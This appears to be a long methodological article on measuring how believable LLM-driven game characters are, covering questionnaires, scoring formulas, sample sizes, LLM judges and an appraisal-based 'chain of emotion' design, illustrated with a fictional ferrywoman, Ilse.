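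People who watch half a minute of someone else talking to an agent may judge it differently from people who have talked to it themselves. In *Establishing reference points for artificial social agent evaluation*, Fitrianie, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2026) published a second set of ratings, from 666 people who had dealt with the agents directly. The total score is the sum of the 24 averages and can range from −72 to 72. Eliza, the imitation psychotherapist, scored −30. ChatGPT, as people knew it in late 2023, scored 0, the voice assistant Alexa scored 4, and a dog scored 30.

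Neither set focuses on game characters. A percentile from the second would compare Ilse with Siri and a robot vacuum cleaner, but few game designers need that comparison. Comparing her with an earlier version of the same character would usually be more useful.

### Statements that mix two judgements

Even a well-tested construct can combine questions that a designer needs to keep apart. For example, a player answering the emotion statements in the scale by Guo and colleagues might strongly agree that Ilse expressed emotions but strongly disagree that she was capable of having feelings, because she is a computer program. The average of the two ratings would suggest a mediocre performance, even though the player thought she was excellent.

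The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire has the same problem, because its emotion construct includes both "can express its feelings" and "experiences emotions". In the tests behind the 2025 paper by Fitrianie and colleagues, 12% of people gave the lowest possible rating on all five emotion statements, and almost nobody gave the highest. Some of those people may have been judging the specific agent, but others were probably rejecting the idea that any machine has emotions.

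Researchers can measure that attitude separately. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which covers people's beliefs about the minds, intentions and emotions of non-human things, alongside a different questionnaire about the system itself. A within-subject study also helps because each player brings the same attitude to both versions. Researchers can also write statements about the character as a person in the story. Players can agree that "Ilse is afraid of the river", just as they can agree that Hamlet is indecisive, without taking a position on whether software feels anything.

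A different problem with measuring personality is that a strong personality may not be pleasant. Guo and colleagues took their five trait statements from the Ten-Item Personality Inventory. That inventory has two items for agreeableness, "critical, quarrelsome" and "sympathetic, warm", but their scale covers only the second. For the other four traits, it also covers only the end that most people would find attractive. The scale's personality score adds all five trait statements to the general statement.

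Here is how a player might rate Ilse and a cheerful but forgettable harbour clerk:

| Statement | Ilse | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Had a personality | 7 | 2 |
| Extraverted and enthusiastic | 2 | 5 |
| Sympathetic and warm | 2 | 6 |
| Dependable and self-disciplined | 6 | 6 |
| Emotionally stable | 4 | 7 |
| Open to new experiences | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **5.0** |

The clerk scores higher, although the player thinks he hardly has a personality. The trait ratings are still useful if the designer reports each one separately and compares it with what the prompt was meant to produce. A 2 for warmth would be a success for Ilse. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire avoids this mistake by measuring only whether the agent has a distinctive character. Fitrianie and colleagues recommend specialised personality questionnaires for finding out which character it has.

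Motivation is the hardest of the three to measure with existing statements. The scale by Guo and colleagues combines "seemed to have its own goals" with acting without input from others, but a character can do one without the other. Ilse can have an obvious goal, paying off her debt, and never speak until a player speaks to her, while a shopkeeper who shouts "Fresh fish!" every thirty seconds acts without any input and seems to want very little. The intentionality construct in the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire doesn't solve this, because statements such as "knows what it is doing" are closer to measuring competence. A sleepwalking Ilse would score low on it and an expert navigation system might score high, but neither score would measure what Ilse or the system wants.

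An older study that Guo and colleagues reviewed, by Bosse and Zwanenburg (2009), used more direct statements. People played a dice game against a character called Anna and then rated, among other things, whether she reacted to their actions, whether she was interested in the game, whether she did not care about the game situation, and whether she wanted to win. Such statements are easy to understand and can detect differences that a general question misses. When Anna also expressed hope and fear about what might happen next, players rated her as more interested in the game, but their rating of "Anna was believable" did not change significantly.

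Guo and colleagues left out the statement "Anna wanted to win the game" because it doesn't apply to virtual agents in general. That is reasonable for a standard scale, but specific wording is useful when the questionnaire is about one character. A designer could write "Ilse wanted to pay off her debt" and "Ilse did not care whether I got across". Since the first statement gives away the answer, it would be better to begin by asking "What does Ilse want?" and count how many players mention the debt. This would test motivation much as the quiz by Gomes and colleagues tests emotion.

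### Why engagement and usability are different questions

Studios often care most about engagement, or how much players want to start and keep interacting with a character. Engagement is also easier to measure than believability, which makes it a tempting substitute. The two are probably related. Poivet and colleagues cite research that links players' good opinions of NPCs to enjoyment, immersion and the motivation to interact.

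Several questionnaires measure engagement. The Game Experience Questionnaire, which is common in games research, covers the player's own state during the game, including flow (being fully absorbed in an activity), challenge, tension, and positive and negative feelings. *POIROT* (2026), a study of murder mystery games, adapted 15 statements about attention and emotional involvement from a questionnaire on immersion. People's answers were very consistent across the statements, with an alpha of 0.93. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire has three statements on engagement, such as whether the interaction captured the user's attention. In its tests, 17% of people gave the top rating on all three, so there may be little room to show an improvement.

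The game can also record how many messages each player sends to Ilse, how long the conversations last, and how many players come back to her the next day when the plot doesn't require it. These measures of behaviour don't depend on how players interpret a questionnaire statement, and they cover everyone who plays rather than the few who fill in a form.

Counts of messages and return visits don't show what players think of a character. A player may send twenty messages because the character keeps misunderstanding the first one, or return every day because she hands out gold. Believable behaviour can also lower the counts. A character who says "Not in this wind. Come at dawn" ends the conversation, while one who greets every remark with delight and a follow-up question could prolong it. A player can also find a character believable but avoid him because he is boring.

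Usability is even further from believability. The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy and effective a system is to use, and gives a score out of 100. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* reports an average of 79.44, which is good and just short of excellent. The same participants rated the characters' personality much lower, so the system was pleasant to use but its characters still needed work.

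Usability is still worth measuring, because a slow reply or a speech recognition failure can spoil a well-written character. The scores need to stay separate, as in *Controlled Yet Natural*, which treated believability, engagement and attitude as three outcomes.

### Matching the questionnaire to the purpose

Few players will answer 90 statements carefully after ten minutes with a game character, so it is better to decide what the test has to show and then choose the shortest questionnaire that can show it.

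| What the designer wants to know | What to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Which version gives a stronger illusion of life | The statements and rule by Gomes and colleagues | They don't cover the character's aims, so add a statement about those |
| Whether players see a personality | The three personality statements in the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire | Answers are less consistent than for most other constructs |
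| Which personality players see | The trait statements by Guo and colleagues, or a full Big Five questionnaire | Report each trait separately and compare it with the prompt |
| Whether players recognise an emotion | The multiple-choice task by Gomes and colleagues | Decide the right answers before the test |
| Whether players credit the character with feelings | The five emotion statements in the Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire | Answers also depend on what players think of machines |
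| Whether players see aims | "Seemed to have its own goals", plus an open question about what the character wants | Rate acting unprompted separately |
| How the character compares with well-known agents | The whole Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire, long or short | The reference sets don't concentrate on game characters |
| Whether players want to keep talking to the character | An engagement questionnaire, together with return visits | Rewards and misunderstandings can raise the counts |
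| Whether the interface gets in the way | The System Usability Scale | A good score reveals nothing about the character |

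## Testing with players and working out the score

Even with a well-chosen questionnaire, a designer has to plan the test before anyone plays, or the results may mean very little. In *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions*, Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatNPC, a game companion whose replies take account of the emotion in the player's words. Eighteen people tried it and answered four questions, such as whether the dialogue felt coherent and whether the responses were human-like. Of their 72 answers, 70 were "very well" or "quite well", and none was negative. But nobody tried a version without the emotion detection, so the answers can't show whether it helped. Eleven of the 18 also gave the same answer to all four questions, which looks more like general goodwill than four separate judgements. Adjeisah and colleagues call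 the study a pilot.

### Planning the test

An ablation can test whether the lost boat and the debt make Ilse seem to have aims of her own, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. A comparison with a scripted Ilse would instead help the studio decide whether to use a language model at all.

People should then talk to Ilse themselves, because a video of somebody else's conversation can't show them how she reacts to them. Silent videos suited Poivet and colleagues' study because everyone saw exactly the same thing and concentrated on how the characters looked and behaved. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 12 people play through interactive stories of about 20 minutes each, and compared their ratings with those of language models that judged the same stories. The players tended to give higher ratings than the models for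 surprise, complexity and, above all, wanting to use the system again. Huang and colleagues suggest that a twist means more to someone who helped to bring it about. This is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the gap came from playing, because the raters who only read the stories were language models rather than people.

Free play makes conversations harder to compare, because one player will ask about the boat and another will talk only about the weather. Giving everyone the same task, such as getting across before dark, and the same minimum time helps with this.

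In a within-subject study, half the players should meet one version first and half the other. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a plan for such a study. Half the players will have three 20-minute sessions with a model that has only a character prompt and, at least a day later, three with a system that also keeps a lasting record of the game world. The other half will use the system with the record first. Both versions use the same model and scenario. A day's break should reduce tiredness, but it won't make players forget the plot. If the first Ilse tells a player about her debt, the player may read the same worry into the second Ilse, who has none. When that would spoil the comparison, it is better to give each version to a separate group and recruit more people.

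Players should answer the questions immediately after each version, as Guo and colleagues advise. In Huang and colleagues' study, people found it hard to compare the early stories reliably by the end of an hour-long session. Players therefore rated each story immediately, but could adjust earlier ratings before submitting the whole set.

The designer should also choose the main measure in advance, because someone who looks through a dozen scores afterwards will probably find one that favours the new version. In the plan in *Orchestrated Reality*, the primary outcome is an 11-item questionnaire on player experience, and attachment to the character comes second. For Ilse, the main measure could be the statement that she "seemed to have her own goals".

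### What researchers usually leave out

Few published tests meet these standards. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, screened 377 papers and analysed 42 in detail, all from between 2023 and early 2026. They counted, among other things, what researchers compared their characters with and what they published:

| What the researchers did | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
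| Compared the system with an ablated version | 19 |
| Compared it with other kinds of machine learning | 9 |
| Compared it with scripted dialogue or static characters | 7 |
| Compared it with human experts | 5 |
| Made no comparison at all | 16 |
| Published the full prompts | 10 |
| Published the code | 13 |
| Reported delays in figures | 7 |

The table is only a rough guide to research on talking characters, because 22 of the papers are about agents in simulations and virtual worlds, such as programs that play *Minecraft*. Researchers were even less open in the 20 papers about characters that players meet, and only three published their code. Just seven papers included scripted dialogue or static characters, which is striking because most studios would otherwise use these.

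The user studies typically had about 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university. Researchers used measures that can't be converted to a common scale, including general game questionnaires, the System Usability Scale, task success and the overlap between generated text and a reference answer. Eight papers don't name the model or describe it fully. The makers of the other models may since have withdrawn them, in which case nobody can repeat those tests.

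Mian and colleagues would like researchers to share a public game, a fixed set of scenarios and a standard protocol that includes registering hypotheses before collecting data. Until then, they ask researchers to report at least the sample size, the full delay players experience and one validated scale of player experience for every study. A designer testing Ilse could also report the exact model version, the prompt and the transcripts with almost no extra work.

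### Turning 36 ratings into one number

For researchers who need a single score, Guo and colleagues provide a formula for their scale. Each letter below stands for a category's score divided by the number of statements in it:

Total = (V + 2B + 2W + S + 3I + 4E + 4P + 2A + O) / 20

V stands for visual properties, B for behaviour, W for awareness, S for social relationships, I for intelligence, E for emotion, P for personality, A for agency and O for overall believability. The weights add up to 20, of which emotion and personality together account for 8.

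The weights reflect how often each category appeared in earlier questionnaires, which isn't evidence of how much each one matters to players. "Seemed to have its own goals" is one of three agency statements and makes up only a thirtieth of the total score, while the five statements about personality traits together make up a sixth. A designer studying motivation could therefore greatly improve it in a character and see little change in the total.

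Two statements are worded in reverse: that the character sometimes behaved inappropriately and that it was unaware of its surroundings. The formula subtracts these ratings from the others in their category. For behaviour, the best possible score is therefore (7 + 7 + 7 + 7 − 1) / 5 = 5.4, and the worst is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 7) / 5 = −0.6. Awareness works the same way. These two categories have a combined weight of 4 and the rest have 16, so the limits of the total are:

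Highest: (16 × 7 + 4 × 5.4) / 20 = 6.68

Lowest: (16 × 1 + 4 × (−0.6)) / 20 = 0.68

A player who chose the middle option for every statement would give the character 4 for emotion but only 2.4 for behaviour, which makes the behaviour look poor for no reason. The usual solution is to subtract each reverse-worded rating from 8 before adding it, so that a 2 becomes a 6. Totals then range from 1 to 7. Every total rises by exactly 0.32, so the change doesn't affect which version scores highest.

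The printed formula also contains a mistake that affects the score. It defines overall believability as the sum of statements 30, 31 and 32, but those are about openness to new experiences, self-awareness and acting without input from others. The statements about overall believability are 34 to 36. Anyone who follows the printed formula will count statements 30 to 32 twice and leave out 34 to 36.

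Designers who omit statements also need to adjust the divisors. If Ilse exists only as text, the visual category is dropped and the weights add up to 19. If she is alone at the river, the social relationships category has two statements instead of four. Keeping the original divisors would lower her score only because the designer used fewer statements.

### An interrogation in virtual reality

Korkiakoski, Sheikhi and colleagues used the scale in *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance*. In their game, the player is a police officer who questions a man suspected of stealing a case of beer from a supermarket. A partner in the next room listens in and offers advice. GPT-4 Turbo generated the lines for both characters, and the game converted the player's speech to text and the replies to speech.

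The study took place in April 2024 with 18 people aged 20 to 25. The researchers recruited them at the University of Oulu and among their own friends and colleagues. Each person played once, for up to 20 minutes. The suspect was guilty in half of the games, and ten of the 18 players reached the right verdict. Nobody played a scripted version or one with parts of the system removed.

Korkiakoski and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 10. These are their scores, with the weights from the formula:

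| Category | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual properties | 6.48 | 1 | 6.48 |
| Behaviour | 8.09 | 2 | 16.18 |
| Awareness | 6.28 | 2 | 12.56 |
| Social relationships | 8.24 | 1 | 8.24 |
| Intelligence | 7.99 | 3 | 23.97 |
| Emotion | 6.16 | 4 | 24.64 |
| Personality | 5.74 | 4 | 22.96 |
| Agency | 5.34 | 2 | 10.68 |
| Overall believability | 7.69 | 1 | 7.69 |
| **Sum** | **62.01** | **20** | **133.40** |

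They report a total of 6.67, which is 133.40 / 20. They mention dividing by the number of categories, but a plain average of the nine scores would be 62.01 / 9 = 6.89. The published total is lower because emotion and personality, where the characters scored below average, have higher weights.

Weighting the score changes which suspect did better. The innocent suspect scores higher than the guilty one with the weights, 6.72 to 6.62, but slightly lower with a plain average, 6.88 to 6.90. Both gaps are far too small to mean anything with nine people in each group, but a designer comparing two versions of a character could easily have taken either one seriously.

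#### Losing points for being in character

The developers wanted a nervous, socially awkward suspect and a partner of few words. Korkiakoski and colleagues therefore count the low ratings for warmth and enthusiasm as a success, although the personality score of 5.74 looks like a weakness. The paper's wording could be misread as saying that the developers wanted warm, enthusiastic characters.

This suspect's score falls as the model plays him better. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. The same flaw in the trait statements let a forgettable harbour clerk outscore Ilse.

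Still, developers could use the same explanation to present any low score as a success. The paper doesn't report scores for individual statements, so readers can't check whether players agreed that the characters had a personality at all. If the developers had written down before the test what ratings they expected for each trait, a match would have been real evidence that the portrayal worked.

The low agency score has a simpler explanation. The characters never moved or did anything except talk.

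#### Little empathy and long waits

Players also filled in part of the Game Experience Questionnaire. They gave 3.03 out of 4 for behavioural involvement, but only 1.23 for empathy and 1.26 for negative feelings. They paid close attention to the characters without feeling much about them. The empathy score may be too low because it includes a question about admiring the characters, and few people would admire a suspected beer thief. Without another version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the players' lack of feeling was due to the model and how much to the story.

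Players waited 6.9 seconds on average for an answer to each question. Speech recognition took about 1.4 seconds, the language model 3.1 and speech synthesis 2.4. The shortest wait was 2 seconds and the longest was over 24. Waits got longer during the game because the program sent the model the whole conversation each time and the replies grew longer.

Players noticed the delay, estimating it at 8.7 seconds on average, but they complained only mildly. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, they gave 3.33 to the statement that the response times harmed realism and 3.61 to the statement that they would have enjoyed a faster game more. Similar delays are common in such systems. Mian and colleagues found delays of 2.6 to 15 seconds for characters that relied on large cloud models, and in the study with the 15-second delay, 40% of participants named it as a problem. ChatNPC took 5 to 8 seconds,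 which Adjeisah and colleagues consider too slow for real-time play.

Delays can also spoil a comparison. If the new version of Ilse looks up old conversations before she speaks, she may answer three seconds later than the old one. Players might then rate her lower even though they like what she says. The designer can avoid this by adding a pause to the old version, then test separately whether players still prefer the new version when only it has the delay.

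### How many players are enough?

The two groups in the interrogation study saw the same character models, but the group with the guilty suspect rated the models' appearance 6.98, while the other group rated it 5.99. Chance can easily produce a gap that large when each group has only nine people.

To plan a larger test, the designer first decides how small a difference would still be worth detecting. In a within-subject study, researchers usually express this as d, the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the players' individual differences. The standard deviation measures how much players vary. If it is 1.2 points for Ilse, a d of 0.5 means that players rate one version 0.6 points higher on average. The number of players needed is approximately

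n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, which researchers call 80% power. For a d of 0.5, the formula gives 31, and a correction for small samples raises this to 34. Separate groups need far more people, because the comparison no longer cancels out the habits of harsh and generous raters:

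| Size of the real difference | Players who try both versions | Players in two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 15 | 52 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 34 | 128 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 199 | 788 |

With 18 players who each try both versions, the chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation difference is about 50%. In a typical study with 28 people, the chance is about 70% if everyone tries both versions, but only about 25% if the researchers split them into two groups.

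Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. With 18 players, a result is significant only if the observed difference is at least half a standard deviation. If the real difference is 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will make it look at least two and a half times as large as it is.

The number of scores matters too. The interrogation study produced nine category scores from the believability scale and three from the Game Experience Questionnaire. Suppose a designer compares two identical versions of Ilse on all twelve. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

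1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or 46%. Real ratings aren't independent, so the figure will be lower in practice, but still well above 5%. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each p-value has to be below about 0.004. The designer would then need about 60 players instead of 34 to detect the same difference. Choosing one main measure in advance costs nothing. The other eleven scores can still suggest what to test next.

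### Language models as judges

Few designers can recruit 34 people every time they change a prompt, so many researchers give another language model a transcript to rate, along with scoring instructions. Others simulate the players as well. *Free Lunch for User Experience* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to create 240 simulated players, who talked to language-model versions of eight characters from games such as *Elden Ring* and *Stardew Valley*. Each simulated player cost 28 cents and took about seven minutes.

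The simulated players behaved in line with their assigned profiles 82.5% of the time, but GPT-4o avoided giving them unattractive traits. Their average openness was 4.69 out of 5, so the researchers had to count anyone below the average as having low openness. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for early prototypes and don't claim that it can replace human players.

#### Where judges agree with people

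In some recent studies, language models used as judges agreed closely with people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's ratings of role-playing characters correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose ratings correlated at 0.88 with each other. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and model judgements of qualities including coherence and persona consistency. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same winner as most human annotators in 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on which aspect of the characters they judged. Some of those comparisons were probably easy, though, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro against the much older GPT-4o.

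Players and model judges agree less when the candidates are closer in quality. Huang and colleagues found that both groups ranked the same two models at the top but disagreed about the middle. This is a serious limitation for a designer who wants to know which of two good versions of Ilse is slightly better.

People don't agree about close cases either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), judges agreed with people 59% of the time on which of two conversations was more satisfying, while two people agreed with each other only 47% of the time. Much of the disagreement was about ties. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, but one judge did so in 7% of pairs and the other in fewer than 1%. So a judge will usually name a winner even when many players wouldn't notice a difference.

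#### Where they don't

Agreement between judges and people also depends on what is being rated, and it tends to be lowest for the qualities that matter most for believability. In *StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy conversations, judges and people agreed modestly on whether a conversation had depth and made progress, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.36. For naturalness and empathy, the correlations were close to zero. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports correlations above 0.5 between Claude Opus 4.5 and people on the content of a reply, but only 0.34 on intentionality and 0.35 on style. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly found stronger agreement on emotional qualities than on how human-like the replies were, even after the researchers showed the judge examples of human ratings. Agreement on emotion was higher there than in *StoryMI*, so a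 judge that works for one kind of conversation may not work for another.

Personality results are mixed. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations for single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and improved when the researchers averaged over many replies. A judge might therefore recognise that Ilse is guarded, especially from a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that a judge's Big Five ratings were within one point of a human's 88% of the time. This is a lenient measure, because on a five-point scale a judge who always answered 3 would be within one point of every rating except 1 and 5. The judge matched the human's rating exactly 62% of the time, and the only human rater was one of the researchers.

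*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying failure. Five models read transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a social robot and rated each conversation from the robot's point of view. Their enjoyment ratings correlated with the people's own at between 0.46 and 0.72, but their comfort ratings correlated negatively, at between −0.44 and −0.67. The models tended to give the highest comfort ratings to the conversations that people had found strangest, apparently because they mistook engagement for comfort. They also gave nearly the same ratings each time they repeated the task, so consistent scores from a model don't show that players would agree with them.

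#### Judges who prefer an honest assistant

Playing a character well sometimes means doing things a good assistant shouldn't. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a test in which someone greets Obi-Wan Kenobi. One reply plays the Jedi master, and the other explains that it comes from an AI. Six of seven people preferred the reply in character, and the seventh chose neither. Of 21 language models, 12 chose the disclaimer, although none of them rated it more creative or more interesting. This is a single example, but anyone using a language model to judge game characters should tell it to reward staying in character.

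Judges may also struggle to tell characters apart. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out which character was speaking in passages from novels, scripts and videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The test was also deliberately hard for models, because it included only passages that another model had got wrong or been unsure about.

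Some model judges give higher scores than others. When three models scored the same stories for Huang and colleagues on a five-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of 1.97, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3.22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 3.58. If a designer changed judges between two tests, Ilse could appear to improve by a point and a half even though her prompt hadn't changed. Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the influence of any one judge. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three judges agreed only moderately with one another about role-playing, but their average followed the human ranking closely.

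Adjeisah and colleagues list other known biases: judges tend to favour long and enthusiastic replies and to give mostly high scores. A short, unenthusiastic reply such as "Not in this wind" could therefore score too low. The researchers told their judge not to reward length or enthusiasm for its own sake, and to give an ordinary acceptable reply 5 or 6 out of 10. Even so, they used its scores only to find weak replies for people to review.

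During development, a language model judge is useful for reading hundreds of Ilse's conversations overnight and picking out those where she contradicts herself or forgets the debt. Before using it for subtler judgments, the designer can test it on transcripts that players have already rated, checking for each questionnaire statement separately whether it ranks the transcripts in the same order. If its rankings match the players' for coherence but not for emotion, the designer can use it to check coherence and have players continue to rate emotion. Players are still needed to judge the delay, because the model doesn't have to wait for Ilse to answer.

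## Making the character's emotions convincing

Suppose players rate Ilse well for coherence but poorly for emotion. They need to see her feelings change within minutes, for reasons they can follow. Adding "You are bitter, and afraid of the river" to her character prompt is the quickest fix, but it may make her sound bitter about everything, even a compliment on her knots.

### Emotion as a judgement about events

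Many psychologists think such reasons come from appraisal, which is judging what an event means for one's own goals. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (Croissant, Frister and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the things a person may judge: whether the event matters to their goals, how certain it is, who is responsible, and whether they can cope with it. When the wind rises, Ilse could lose her only boat, she doesn't know whether she will, nobody is to blame, and she can stay ashore. Fear fits this combination. If a passenger had untied the boat out of spite, she would have someone to blame and would more likely be angry.

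Smith and Carette, in *Design Foundations for Emotional Game Characters*, point out that theories other than appraisal start from changes in the body or from the survival value of expressing emotion, and that psychologists haven't agreed on a single theory. They think a game can use any coherent model that gives players the experience the designer wants. Appraisal is convenient because a game already tracks events and its designer already knows what the characters want.

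Before language models, programmers turned appraisal into rules. They often started from the OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, which arranges emotions in a kind of decision tree. A program using it checks, among other things, whether an event affects the character or someone else, and whether it is good or bad for them. If a stranger's boat sinks, the program follows the branch for other people, then the one for bad events, and makes Ilse feel sorry for the stranger. Popescu, Broekens and van Someren built GAMYGDALA, an emotion engine for games, on this model. Smith's own engine, EMgine, also calculates how strong an emotion is and how it fades. Smith turned scenes from films into test cases for it. For example, when Anna freezes solid in Disney's *Frozen*, the engine should output grief as her sister Elsa's emotion.

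With rules like these, a designer can look up exactly why a character is angry. But someone has to decide in advance how each kind of event affects each goal, and a player who can type anything will soon say something that no rule covers. Croissant and colleagues add that psychologists can't yet describe appraisal completely enough to program it. They suggest that language models may avoid this problem because their training text contains a great deal about how people react to events and why.

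### The emotion has to fit

A character that shows emotion isn't always believable. Demeure, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud (2012) tested this with Greta, an animated assistant, in *How is Believability of Virtual Agent Related to Warmth, Competence, Personification*. They asked 104 French-speaking volunteers to imagine losing a card game on a new computer, then showed them videos of Greta's reaction. In some she was sorry ("Oh no! You lost! This game is too hard."). In others she gloated ("Ah Ah, you lost! Hard cheese!"), looked or sounded frightened for no obvious reason, or did nothing.

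According to the OCC model, feeling sorry is the fitting reaction. Greta averaged 3.50 out of 7 for believability when she was sorry. The unfitting emotions scored lower, at 2.73 for gloating and 2.76 for fear, but still higher than no reaction, at 2.05.

Which emotions fit a character depends on its role. Before the experiment, 40 students imagined a human presenter reacting in the same ways and judged gloating less appropriate than sympathy but just as plausible. Gloating would probably be acceptable from a rival at the card table, but a software assistant is supposed to be on the user's side. Even so, one viewer found Greta's irony disagreeable, while another thought it gave her depth.

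The ratings warrant some caution. Even the best average is below the middle of the scale, and nobody actually lost a game. The French word for "believable" in the question was *crédible*, which can also mean "trustworthy", so some viewers may have been judging whether to take Greta's advice.

### Feeling first, reply second

Croissant and colleagues built appraisal into a language-model character by having the model describe the character's feelings before it writes her reply. They call the design a chain of emotion. Each time the player types something, the game goes through five steps:

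1. It adds the player's message to the stored conversation.
2. It sends the model the character prompt, the conversation and all earlier descriptions of the character's feelings, with a request to describe briefly what the character feels now and why.
3. It stores the new description.
4. It calls the model again with everything stored so far and requests the character's reply.
5. It shows the player only the reply.

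The model appraises events in step 2, where its input includes the character's situation and personality and it has to give a reason for the feeling. No rule connects events to emotions. The game keeps every description, so one feeling can develop out of the last. The drawback is that, unlike EMgine, this method has nothing that makes an old feeling fade. If the model once describes Ilse as furious over a harmless joke, that description stays in its input and may affect her replies for the rest of the conversation.

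The extra call also takes time. Adjeisah and colleagues timed a similar step in ChatNPC, the game companion that responds to the player's emotions. Each answer took 14 to 20 seconds when a language model summarised the player's emotion, and 5 to 8 seconds when a small classifier chose from 28 emotions instead. The answers matched the reference replies about equally well with either method.

#### One turn of a break-up

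The test scene takes place in a café. Chibitea has been with the player for seven years and expects a proposal, but the player has come to break up. The character prompt describes Chibitea as reserved and sensitive but also fun-loving and open-minded. It instructs the model to remind the player of happy memories and of how well the two suit each other.

The player writes, "I am sorry but I think we need to break up." The game stores this message and requests a description of Chibitea's feelings. A preprint of the same paper, by Croissant, Schofield and colleagues (2023), prints the replies but not these descriptions, so this example is invented: "Chibitea feels stunned, because they came here expecting a proposal, and afraid of losing seven years together." The game stores this description too, and the model then writes the reply. In the printed conversation, Chibitea falters ("I... I never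 expected this"), finds the decision hard to understand, promises to respect it, and says the love remains.

The researchers gave the same message to two simpler versions. The first had the conversation in its input but no description of feelings, and its Chibitea was "shocked and hurt" and asked to work things out. The second had only the character prompt and the latest message. Its Chibitea was confused and sad, which seems reasonable. But when the player then asked how Chibitea felt, the break-up was no longer in the model's input, and Chibitea described "a mix of excitement and anticipation" about the serious talk to come.

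### Three tests with GPT-3.5

Croissant and colleagues ran three studies, all with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that is now far behind the best ones.

The first used 42 multiple-choice questions from a test of emotional understanding designed for people, such as what Clara most likely feels when she receives a gift. Guessing would get about 8 right. The model got 24 right when it saw each question separately, and 31 when its input also included the earlier questions and its own answers. When it also had to work out the person's feeling from the situation before choosing an answer, it got 35. Only the improvement from 31 to 35 supports the design, and it is weak evidence. The model got five questions right that it had previously got wrong, and one wrong that it had previously got right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

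The second study compared the wording of the three versions in one conversation each, with the player's lines fixed in advance. A word-counting program gave the chain-of-emotion version a higher score for "authenticity" (82.6) than the versions with conversation memory (61.9) and without it (61.5). That score comes from research on how people write when they lie, so it has more to do with honesty than with the illusion of life. The advantage also disappeared when real players wrote their own lines. In those conversations, the chain-of-emotion version had a significantly less positive tone, which seems right for a character whose partner is leaving.

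In the third study, 30 people played the break-up with all three versions in the summer of 2023, in varying order. After each one they rated 12 statements, four of them adapted from the dice-game study by Bosse and Zwanenburg. These are some of the averages:

| Statement or question | Character prompt only | With conversation memory | With chain of emotion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions were natural | 4.43 | 4.89 | 5.71 | 0.03 |
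| Reacted to my input | 5.43 | 6.29 | 6.54 | 0.04 |
| Sensitive to others' feelings | 5.14 | 5.39 | 6.25 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour was human-like | 4.82 | 5.36 | 5.75 | 0.15 |
| Did not care about the scenario | 3.32 | 3.14 | 3.32 | 0.78 |
| How warm? | 6.07 | 6.38 | 5.55 | 0.09 |
| How competent? | 5.39 | 5.39 | 5.11 | 0.19 |

The second and third versions differ only in the description of feelings, so comparing them isolates its effect. The difference in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.04), and the difference in naturalness was borderline (p = 0.05). For reacting to input, most of the gain came from adding memory. The chain-of-emotion version had the highest average on all seven favourable statements about believability and emotional intelligence, which is encouraging, although general goodwill towards that version may explain some of it.

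#### Figures that don't add up

Only three of the twelve results were significant, and none would remain significant if the threshold were divided by the number of tests. The statistics have other problems.

Croissant and colleagues state that ratings ranged from 0 to 6, but five of the averages are above 6. The scale probably ran from 1 to 7, which would not change how the versions rank.

The degrees of freedom are a more serious problem. These are two numbers that researchers report with this kind of test, and they depend on how many people took part and how the analysis treated them. If N players each rate k versions, the numbers are:

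Within-subject analysis: k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1)

Separate groups of N people: k − 1 and k(N − 1)

With 30 players and three versions, the within-subject analysis should have 2 and 58 degrees of freedom. The paper reports 2 and 84, which is what three separate groups of 29 people would give. The analysis seems to have treated each player as three different people, which would lose the main advantage of a within-subject study. A correct analysis could therefore find stronger effects as easily as weaker ones.

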